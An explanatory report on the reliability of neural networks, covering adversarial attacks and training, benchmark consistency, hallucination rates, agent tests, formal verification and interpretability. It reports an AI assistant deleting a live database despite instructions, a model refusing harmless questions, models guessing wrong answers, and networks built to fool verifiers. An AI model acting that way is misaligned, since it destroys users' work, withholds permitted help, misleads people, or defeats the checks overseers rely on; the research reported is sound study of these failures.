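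Adversarial training had a larger and more consistent effect. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the success rate of attacks from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness. They also resisted attacks better when the attacker moved the added string from the end of the text to a point 90 percent of the way through. No model reliably resisted attacks that placed the string at the beginning.

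Howe and colleagues also compared the computing power needed for attack and defence. At every model size they studied, if the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep succeeding 2 percent of the time by using less than twice as much as before. The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more computing power than defending it, but the experiments did not reach that point.

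These percentages come from attacks that search for the inputs a model handles worst, so they are not failure rates in service. A component may receive such inputs every day if it is exposed to attackers, but only rarely if nobody can attack it. A failed attack also does not show that every other attack would fail. Showing that would take a mathematical proof about the particular network.

### Comparing commercial models

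In *Nature* in 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported that larger and more instructable language models had become less reliable. They compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Earlier models often avoided answering, while later ones gave more correct answers but also many more plausible wrong ones, and people checking the answers often missed the errors. Even the best models made mistakes on easy questions, although their answers had become more stable when a question was reworded.

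Those models are now several generations old. The comparison also could not separate the effects of size and training, because developers had trained many of the later models to follow instructions and please users. A model of any size may learn to guess if it is rewarded for answers that sound helpful.

Comparisons between today's commercial models have the same weakness. Companies often do not disclose parameter counts, and a new generation usually also brings new data and training methods. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly, compared with 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without knowing the size of either model, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from extra parameters. A fair test would require training several models of each size on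 the same data by the same method, and specifying whether the larger models get more computing power.

### Accuracy and consistency on easy questions

A commercial model's average error rate doesn't show whether its errors recur on the same inputs or occur at random. Suppose two components are each wrong 1 percent of the time. If the first always fails on the same 1 percent of inputs, running it again won't help, but testers who find those inputs can keep them from reaching it. If the second fails at random on 1 percent of its attempts at any input, running it three times and taking a majority vote would reduce its error rate to about 3 in 10,000, but testers can't identify any input as safe.

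Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both kinds of error on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related versions. They asked each of 18 models every question six times, then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four versions in a family four times.

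The five most consistent models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when all 16 answers had to be right. The table shows selected models, and its middle column gives the chance that four tries at the same question produce both right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right on one try | Mixed results in four tries | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
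| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 2.3% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 3.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 3.8% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 5.3% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 6.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 24.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 31.0% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated on a few questions, which it nearly always got wrong. As a result, it got 16 out of 16 much more often than the roughly 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶) expected if its errors were independent. The weakest models gave different answers across tries far more often.

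Errors were also uneven within families. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four versions, so a tester who tried a single version would often have missed the problem. Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three versions combined. Taking a vote among several models would therefore help less than one would expect from their individual error rates.

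Companies' flagship models were usually more consistent than their cheaper ones. However, Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored higher than its flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, although their margins of error overlap. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored lower than Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because Opus refused to answer some harmless questions. These tiers are at best a rough guide to size.

Models were much more reliable when they reasoned more before answering, with no change in their parameters. Gemini 4 Carbon's chance of getting all 16 answers right rose from 63.1 percent at low effort to 80.5 percent at high effort, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose from 35.3 to 67.6 percent. Extra reasoning helped most with text and symbols. It helped much less with misread images, which caused about 73 percent of all wrong answers.

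Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores are not error rates for everyday use. They also dropped questions that more than one of four people had answered incorrectly. On the remaining questions, individual people working alone were right 90.8 percent of the time, less often than the best models. Nobody tested whether people would get all 16 answers right.

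### Guessing and admitting ignorance

A component that recognises when it doesn't know can hand over to a person or a fallback system. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested this with 6,000 difficult factual questions, telling models to answer only if they were confident. They defined the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + refusals).

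The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, so it measures the tendency to guess rather than the overall share of wrong answers. GPT-5 answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and had a rate of 81 percent, so it answered 49 percent of all the questions wrongly. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, a cheaper model, answered only 16 percent correctly, but its rate was 26 percent, so it answered about 22 percent of all the questions wrongly. Among models with published sizes, larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower rates.

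In the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent each. LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 gives the most correct answers, at 79 percent. A low hallucination rate alone does not make a model useful, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. But these results show that a small model and a leading commercial model can both learn to decline a question instead of answering it wrongly.

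### Agents and the worst failures

Errors can do more damage when a model acts on its own. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers ran each of 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times. They also reworded instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats.

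Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but the researchers' overall measure of reliability improved only a little. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Newer models were better at estimating their chance of success, though on the research tasks they were no better at telling which attempts had succeeded.

Larger models generally had better robustness and confidence estimates and broke fewer rules, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that a weak model can score well on their consistency formula by always failing the hard tasks. The formula gives an agent with success rate p on a task a score of (2p − 1)², so an agent that succeeds on four runs out of five scores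 0.36, while one that fails every time scores a perfect 1.

Some of the variation between runs comes from random choices and from the way servers schedule their calculations. Engineers can remove this variation in a model of any size by fixing both. The model will then give the same answer whenever it receives the same input, even if that answer is wrong.

In high-reliability roles, the frequency of the worst failures matters most. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In their own tests, the newest models broke rules less often and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem.

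Better average accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer catastrophes. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, but the proportion of errors that do serious harm rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, perhaps because users trust it with more. It still causes serious harm once in every 10,000 tasks. Averaging the severity of violations can also hide rare disasters, so Rabanser and colleagues leave their severity score out of their overall measure. That score weights a minor violation at 0.25 and a severe one at 1, so four minor violations count as much as one severe one.

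Their tests are also far too small to measure such disasters. Running 26 customer-service tasks five times each gives 130 runs per model. Even if those runs were independent and none ended in a severe failure, they would rule out only failure rates above about 2.3 percent per task, by the 3/r rule. Kelly and colleagues collected 3,264 answers from each model, and a perfect score on that many independent questions would rule out only error rates above about one in 1,100.

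## Proving how a neural network will behave

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In formal verification, engineers specify a set of inputs and a property that the output must have. A program then tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find an input that violates it. The set can be infinite, such as every speed between 100 and 1,200 feet per second. Opponents of large models argue that such models are too large to verify this way.

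### From a range of inputs to a bound

Consider a network with one input x and two neurons. One neuron computes a = max(0, x), the other computes b = max(0, −x), and the output is y = a + b. The function max(0, z) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU neuron is on when z is positive and off otherwise. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

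The simplest method calculates the range of possible values one step of the network at a time. Since a and b each lie between 0 and 1, y must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows a and b to equal 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

Splitting a neuron into its on and off cases removes the slack. If the first neuron is on, x is between 0 and 1, so b is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If it is off, x is between −1 and 0, so a is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

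Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. So a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when these bounds are added, so a + b is at most 1. The best current tools start with straight-line bounds like these and split neurons or divide the input range only when the bounds are too loose.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that tools for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, so they never certify a false property but may fail to prove a true one. This can happen when a tool runs out of time before the bounds are tight enough.

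### Why exact proof can take so long

Once each neuron is fixed as on or off, a ReLU network is a linear function that standard methods can check quickly. Verification is difficult because there are so many combinations. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Many of them can't occur, just as the two neurons above are never on together, but a tool has to rule them out.

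*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, because it only requires running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving any 3-SAT problem. Solving a 3-SAT problem means assigning true or false to each variable so that every clause, such as "p or q or not r", is true.

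The proof turns each puzzle into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + s))

equals 1 if at least one of p, q and s is true, and 0 if none is. It needs only one ReLU neuron, and "not r" is simply 1 − r. Adding the results for n clauses gives n only when every clause is true. A few more neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A tool that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a method that does.

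This result concerns the worst case, and hand-written programs can encode the same puzzles. Engineers cannot use it to predict how long a proof will take for their own network.

### ACAS Xu: proofs about 45 small networks

The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a table of the best advisory for each situation, but the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Researchers compressed it into 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and the same layout as the 13,305-parameter control network described earlier.

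The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. The outputs are scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score. It has a separate network for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation.

Because these inputs are physical measurements, engineers could write down what the networks should do. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with Reluplex, a program that searches for a counterexample to each. It temporarily lets neurons hold inconsistent values, repairs them step by step, and splits a neuron only after several repairs have failed. The table shows seven of the properties.

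| Property | Result | Time for completed checks |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 8 and 3.5 hours |
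| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | Unfinished for 1 network | – |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted for 1 network | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved the other three properties for one network each, taking about 6 to 50 hours per proof. It had to check far fewer than 2^300 cases. For the first property, it made about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, and the longest chain of nested splits averaged 47.

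The two refuted properties failed for different reasons. The 35 failures of the second property were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The engineers did not really need this requirement. The counterexample to the last property was a real disagreement with the original table, which simulations had already shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

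These properties concern a single decision, but a collision depends on a series of decisions and on how the aircraft move between them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the decisions and the motion together. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, started from every possible near-collision, and worked backwards one second at a time to check whether the system could have reached any of them from a safe distance.

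The search found near-collisions within about a minute, and they also happened when the original networks were run without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. The search did not cover the table that the networks replaced, so it does not show whether compressing the table into networks caused the faults.

Random testing would have found few of these cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, and an average of 0.07 when the vertical separation was changing. Across 150 million same-altitude simulations, the aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a near-collision, but the backward search found a near-collision at 882 feet per second.

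Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. The method only requires running the networks on grid points, so it would work for a network of any size if the system has few enough possible states. The proof applies to the version with rounding, so builders who wanted to rely on it would have to include the rounding step in the real system.

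Both papers describe the networks as an early prototype, and neither reports that they entered service. ACAS Xu therefore shows what engineers can prove about small networks, but it provides no record of how they perform in service.

### What the tools can prove now

The tools have improved greatly since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 tools on standard problems. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, proving 139 and refuting 47, within the limit of 116 seconds per check. One of them, PyRAT, completed each of the first 45 checks in under three seconds, excluding start-up time. In 2017, the completed checks of the first property took an average of 2.7 hours per network.

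The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of the checks in the main track (3,164 of 3,373). It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the problems.

| Network | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The drone returns to a stable state | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advisories follow the written rules | 186 of 186 |
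| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same | 160 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | The output stays on one side of a limit | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same as for the transformers | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count predicts these results poorly. The tool settled every check on VGG16 but only 61.5 percent of those on transformers about 1,800 times smaller. The comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the VGG16 checks allowed only one pixel to change, and the organisers of the transformer problem had removed cases that a basic method could prove. Even so, it rules out any simple limit on how many parameters a network can have before such checks fail.

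A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks. That result needs some caution because the organisers had removed most of the cases with counterexamples, so these checks would rarely expose a tool that certified false properties. ACT also received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers on other problems.

Small networks built from 3-SAT puzzles also test the worst-case argument. The competition included 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved them all. Exact verification is still NP-complete, but even networks designed to encode hard puzzles can be manageable at this size.

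### What makes a network hard to verify

The tool needs to split a neuron only if the neuron is unstable, meaning it could be either on or off for the inputs in question. If a neuron's input is always positive or always negative across that set, the neuron is stable and the tool can treat it as a fixed linear step. A network with a million stable neurons may be easier to verify than one with a few hundred unstable ones.

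A program called ReluSplitter shows the effect directly by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. Suppose a neuron is always on and passes along a value z between 0 and 2. Two neurons can replace it, because

z = 1 + max(0, z − 1) − max(0, 1 − z).

Both new neurons switch state at z = 1. The rewrite doesn't change the network's behaviour, but a tool may now have to analyse several cases. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 120 checks in a set that included networks rewritten this way, while a deliberately simple tool that never splits neurons settled 52.

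A proof can also take longer when it covers a larger set of inputs. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested whether an ACAS Xu advisory could change when the inputs moved slightly away from a chosen point. For one point, the proof for the same network took 6 seconds when each input could move by 0.01 and about four hours when it could move by 0.1. Networks with two inputs are easier to verify because a tool can cut the input region into small squares, which helps explain the results for lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters.

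Training can also make proofs easier. Developers can add a penalty for loose bounds, so that training favours networks a tool can analyse. Ladner and colleagues report results for a seven-layer image classifier trained this way on CIFAR-10. When the developers trained it to withstand changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255, the tool ran out of time on 6.6 percent of checks. When they trained the same architecture for changes of 8 levels, the tool ran out of time on 1.3 percent, even though each check covered many more images.

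This lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 84 to 57 percent. At 8 levels, the tool could prove that the classifier was both correct and stable on 35 percent of images. The best classifier trained by Bartoldson and colleagues got 74 percent right under attacks of about the same strength, but without a proof.

Size still has some effect, because every extra neuron takes time to analyse and might be unstable. A wider version of the CIFAR-10 classifier left 14.3 percent of the 2-level checks unfinished, more than twice as many as the narrower one. At 8 levels, the two versions were almost equal.

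Language models are much harder to verify. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 possible ten-token texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every text in the worst case. The number of texts depends on the vocabulary size and the text length, so a model with fewer parameters would not reduce it. Engineers need a more structured set of inputs, such as texts that follow a fixed grammar.

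*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses a much narrower question, whether GPT-2's next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the input text change very slightly. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 percent of cases at one size of change, but some certificates in the experiments were wrong. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no wrong certificates, but the share of cases certified fell to 40 percent. Because they chose the factor by experiment, the result is strong evidence rather than a strict proof.

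Engineers have proved limited properties of a network with 138 million parameters, so a large parameter count does not always rule out proof. But Kimi K2 is about 7,000 times larger, and no proof in the competition comes close to covering everything such a model might write.

### Statistical guarantees for larger networks

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives that answer with probability p greater than one half, then no change to the input smaller than

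R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority answer. Here R is the ordinary straight-line distance between inputs, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard bell curve has probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is 0.64.

Changing the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The formula comes from the worst case, in which the cloud moves straight towards a flat boundary with all the wrong answers behind it. If 90 percent of the cloud starts on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the centre, so the centre must move that far before half of the cloud is on the wrong side.

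As with testing, a larger network makes each run take more computation but does not change the guarantee. Some competition tools use another statistical method, conformal prediction, to handle larger networks, but the resulting guarantee also holds only with a stated probability.

Smoothing has several costs:

- **Many runs.** Nobody knows p exactly, so it has to be estimated from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9 percent confidence, and R is about 3.8σ. Doing this for 30 video frames a second would take 3 million runs a second. Doubling R without adding more noise would take about 500 trillion copies per frame.
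- **Lower accuracy.** More noise increases the possible radius but hides the details that the network needs to give the right answer.
- **Small changes only.** Suppose each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. For a colour image with 150,528 values, a total distance of 0.64 spread evenly changes each value by about 0.0016, less than half of one brightness level out of 255.

Cutting the chance of a false certificate from one in 1,000 to one in a billion takes only about three times as many copies for the same lower limit on p. However, the certificate covers only the smoothed system near one input, and although it shows that the answer is stable there, the answer may be wrong.

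### Limits that do not come from size

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics chips may add the same numbers in different orders, so the deployed network can behave differently from the one in the proof.

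*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) found inputs for which rounding errors made two verifiers' guarantees false. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations and change their behaviour in response. These networks fooled every verifier the researchers tested. An ordinary network would probably not contain such a mechanism, but a buyer who does not trust the supplier can't assume that. Szász and colleagues argue that proofs covering the arithmetic a computer actually performs would take much more computation.

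Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

Perception has a deeper problem, because a proof needs an exact statement to prove. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes VNN-LIB, a standard language in which engineers state the properties that verifiers check. Engineers can limit each pixel's value to a range and require one output to exceed another. But such ranges cannot define a pedestrian, who may be running, carrying an umbrella or half hidden behind a van.

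Researchers usually prove only that small changes to a particular photograph leave its label unchanged. The proof does not show that the original label is correct, and it covers only images very close to that photograph. One competition problem involves movements of a robot's camera that can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Even thousands of such proofs would not cover most street scenes.

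Another approach uses a second network to draw the images. In one competition problem, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and draws a road with a vehicle at that distance. The verifier checks whether another network estimates the distance correctly. With only five inputs, α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 checks, proving 8 and refuting 12. But the proofs cover only scenes that the generator can draw, which may not include, for example, a vehicle lying on its side.

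AI tools can now write proofs about conventional software more quickly, but engineers still lack the definition of a pedestrian they would need to prove that a neural network detects pedestrians correctly. Without that definition, they also have no complete requirement to trace through the design, as they normally must for certification.

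## Whether engineers must understand a model from the inside

Some confidence in a component comes from knowing how it works. An engineer who understands a relay can predict which parts will wear out and what will happen when they do, without waiting for thousands of relays to fail. Critics of large models argue that nobody can understand a billion parameters this way. Their objection matters only if a reliability claim requires that kind of understanding, and it counts against large models in particular only if smaller ones are easier to understand.

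### Scorzato's argument from assumptions

Scorzato makes the most careful case that understanding is needed. He argues that every error estimate rests on assumptions. However much data a scientist collects, infinitely many models fit it, and for any prediction, some of those models make it. Data alone therefore can't show which predictions to trust. Testing the assumptions helps but can never fully confirm them. Physicists tested Newton's laws for more than two centuries before finding that they do not always hold.

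An error estimate therefore needs a set of credible rival models. If the rivals all predict nearly the same thing, the error is probably small. In established sciences, researchers mostly agree on which rivals to include. Scorzato argues that they agree because they keep the models that offer the best compromises between accuracy and simplicity, and drop any that need more assumptions to fit the evidence equally well.

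An assumption is anything a person would need to reproduce the model's predictions. Scorzato compares neural networks with textbook science and with two older kinds of learned model. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of measured features into a probability, and a random forest combines many decision trees, each built with some random choices.

| Kind of model | What determines its predictions | How its makers can state where it applies |
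|---|---|---|
| Textbook scientific model | A few equations and constants, plus shared background science | Ranges of measurable quantities |
| Logistic regression | The chosen features, since the data fix one best set of coefficients | Ranges of the features |
| Random forest | The features, the settings and some random choices | Ranges of the features |
| Deep neural network | The architecture, the initial weights and the training data | Almost never stated |

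The initial weights are on the list because nobody has found a simple rule for which details of training matter. Physicists face a similar problem with simulations that take long chains of random steps. They often can't prove that such a simulation settles on one answer, but their rules of thumb and diagnostic checks work well in practice. If similar rules existed for neural networks, Scorzato would accept them and drop the initial weights from the list. His view that no such rule is available is supported by the experiments in which copies of a network that differed only in their random seed diverged on unfamiliar images.

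Scorzato calls the length of the shortest possible list the model's epistemic complexity. Inventing new terms could make any list short. For example, someone could define a "p-cat" as any picture that a given network labels a cat, and then describe the whole network in one line. Scorzato rules this out by requiring that terms refer to measurable things. "P-cat" doesn't qualify, because a change too small for a person to see can turn a picture the network confidently labels a cat into one it confidently labels a dog.

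High complexity indirectly makes reliability harder to estimate. Reviewers cannot examine assumptions that they cannot list. They also struggle to decide which of a network's countless variants are credible rivals, so the set of rivals grows, and the margin of error with it. Progress becomes hard to recognise too, since an adjustment that improves one result may worsen another without anybody noticing.

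Scorzato accepts that simply counting parameters is no objection to a model, and that complexity by itself is no objection either when no simpler model can do the same job. He doesn't ask anyone to follow every computing step. Even the best experts can't follow the millions of operations in a physics simulation, but they can understand the few equations that determine them, and that is enough. He calls the demand for the full mechanism "an act of desperation" by people who don't know which details matter. He also accepts that reliability can rest on an independent check of each answer where somebody can make one, although he doubts that such checks are practical in real-time safety systems.

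He also softened his conclusion. In the first version of the paper, he called interpretability, which he equates with low epistemic complexity, a precondition for assessing reliability. In the revised version, he calls it a precondition for a "plausible assessment".

Even the softer claim fits scientific theories better than it fits components. An engineer installs one particular network with its weights frozen, and its behavior does not depend on what network another seed would have produced. Testing it on fresh cases drawn from real use puts an upper bound on its failure rate, whatever assumptions are built into it. Scorzato answers that future data may not resemble past data, but that is equally true for a model with two parameters. The length of a model's list of assumptions is also a poor measure of its sensitivity. A short seed regenerates all of a network's initial weights, so they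 add almost nothing to the list, yet changing the seed can change the network's answers.

The last column of the table matters more for safety. If engineers can state the permitted range of every input, the system can refuse to act outside those ranges. They can do this for a collision-avoidance network that receives distances, angles and speeds, and could still do so if the network were a thousand times larger. But no range of pixel values separates familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones, so this check doesn't work for camera images. Scorzato's comparison with random forests supports this. They also depend on random details of training, but he thinks their limits are easier to define because they work from well-defined features.

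### The case for readable models

If a network has too many assumptions to read, engineers could use a model whose assumptions fit on a page. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She objected to building an opaque model and then a simpler one to explain it. If the simpler model matched the original everywhere, the original would be unnecessary, so the simpler model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original in 90 percent of cases, it misdescribes the other 10 percent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

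Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, can draw on more than 130 factors. On data from Florida, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted about as well as COMPAS. Rudin's explanation is that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. Having many equally good models makes the outcome of training unpredictable, but it also lets developers choose one they can read.

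The best-known example comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was among the most accurate. But a system that learned explicit rules from the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody knew about.

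Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), with records of 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model adds up one curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here p is the estimated probability of death. A doctor can look at each curve separately. Asthma again lowered the estimated risk, but it has its own term, which a doctor can delete or correct. The model was no less accurate than a random forest in this case. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the random forest.

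Ordinary testing would not have exposed the danger. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model that used the pattern scored better than one that ignored it. Someone who already suspected the problem could have found it in the neural network by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without. With the readable model, people found the pattern without looking for it. They still needed enough medical knowledge to see that it was dangerous, and they might have missed a harmful pattern that looked medically sensible. They also could not get a failure rate from reading the curves. Because the pattern came from the hospital records, a network with a few hundred weights could have learned it as easily as one with a billion.

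### Where no readable model competes

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables in which each column means something. A pedestrian detector receives brightness values, and no single pixel makes a pedestrian more or less likely, so a separate curve for each pixel would be useless. Separate curves for words have a similar problem, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. For images, Rudin and colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head of a known species of bird, and show the user the match. These networks identify birds almost as accurately as ordinary ones. But a deep network still determines which patches count as similar, and the user can't see why.

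A readable model also stops being useful when there is too much of it to read. Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmissions has nearly 4,000 features. A doctor can sort the terms by their effect on one patient's score and read the top few, but hardly anybody will review 4,000 curves before the model goes into service. MIRI quotes a textbook on programs produced by simulated evolution, which consist of explicit instructions but are often so long and so full of irrelevant parts that finding the working core by hand is "sometimes almost impossible". MIRI adds that a user can at least get the probability of a given statement from a very large probabilistic model, while a rule system of the same size may not allow even that.

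In vision and language, engineers who insist on a model they can understand must usually accept a much weaker one or use none. A weak pedestrian detector misses pedestrians even if everyone understands how it works. The practical alternative is to learn to interpret the networks that perform well.

### How far researchers can read large networks

The 2013 view that capable methods are opaque still looked right in 2023. In an OpenAI project that year, which used one language model to explain the neurons of another, about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. In a small model that Anthropic studied the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for clarity. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate these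 concepts, and studied it instead of the first.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction as a separate "pole". Roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be one job that had spread during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

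Two of Cammarata's results concern model size. Versions of an old image classifier, retrained with an improved design, were broadly readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version had one neuron for cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. In the original design, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense, but changing the architecture raised the share that did to 99 or 100 percent with the same size and training data. If these findings hold, design explains the earlier difficulty in understanding neurons better than the number of parameters does. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how much weak activity is included.

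Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested parts of the claim in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter model contributes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its triggers include both software and scripture, but its contribution is the same each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a single fact wrong, although most of those neurons stood for related concepts.

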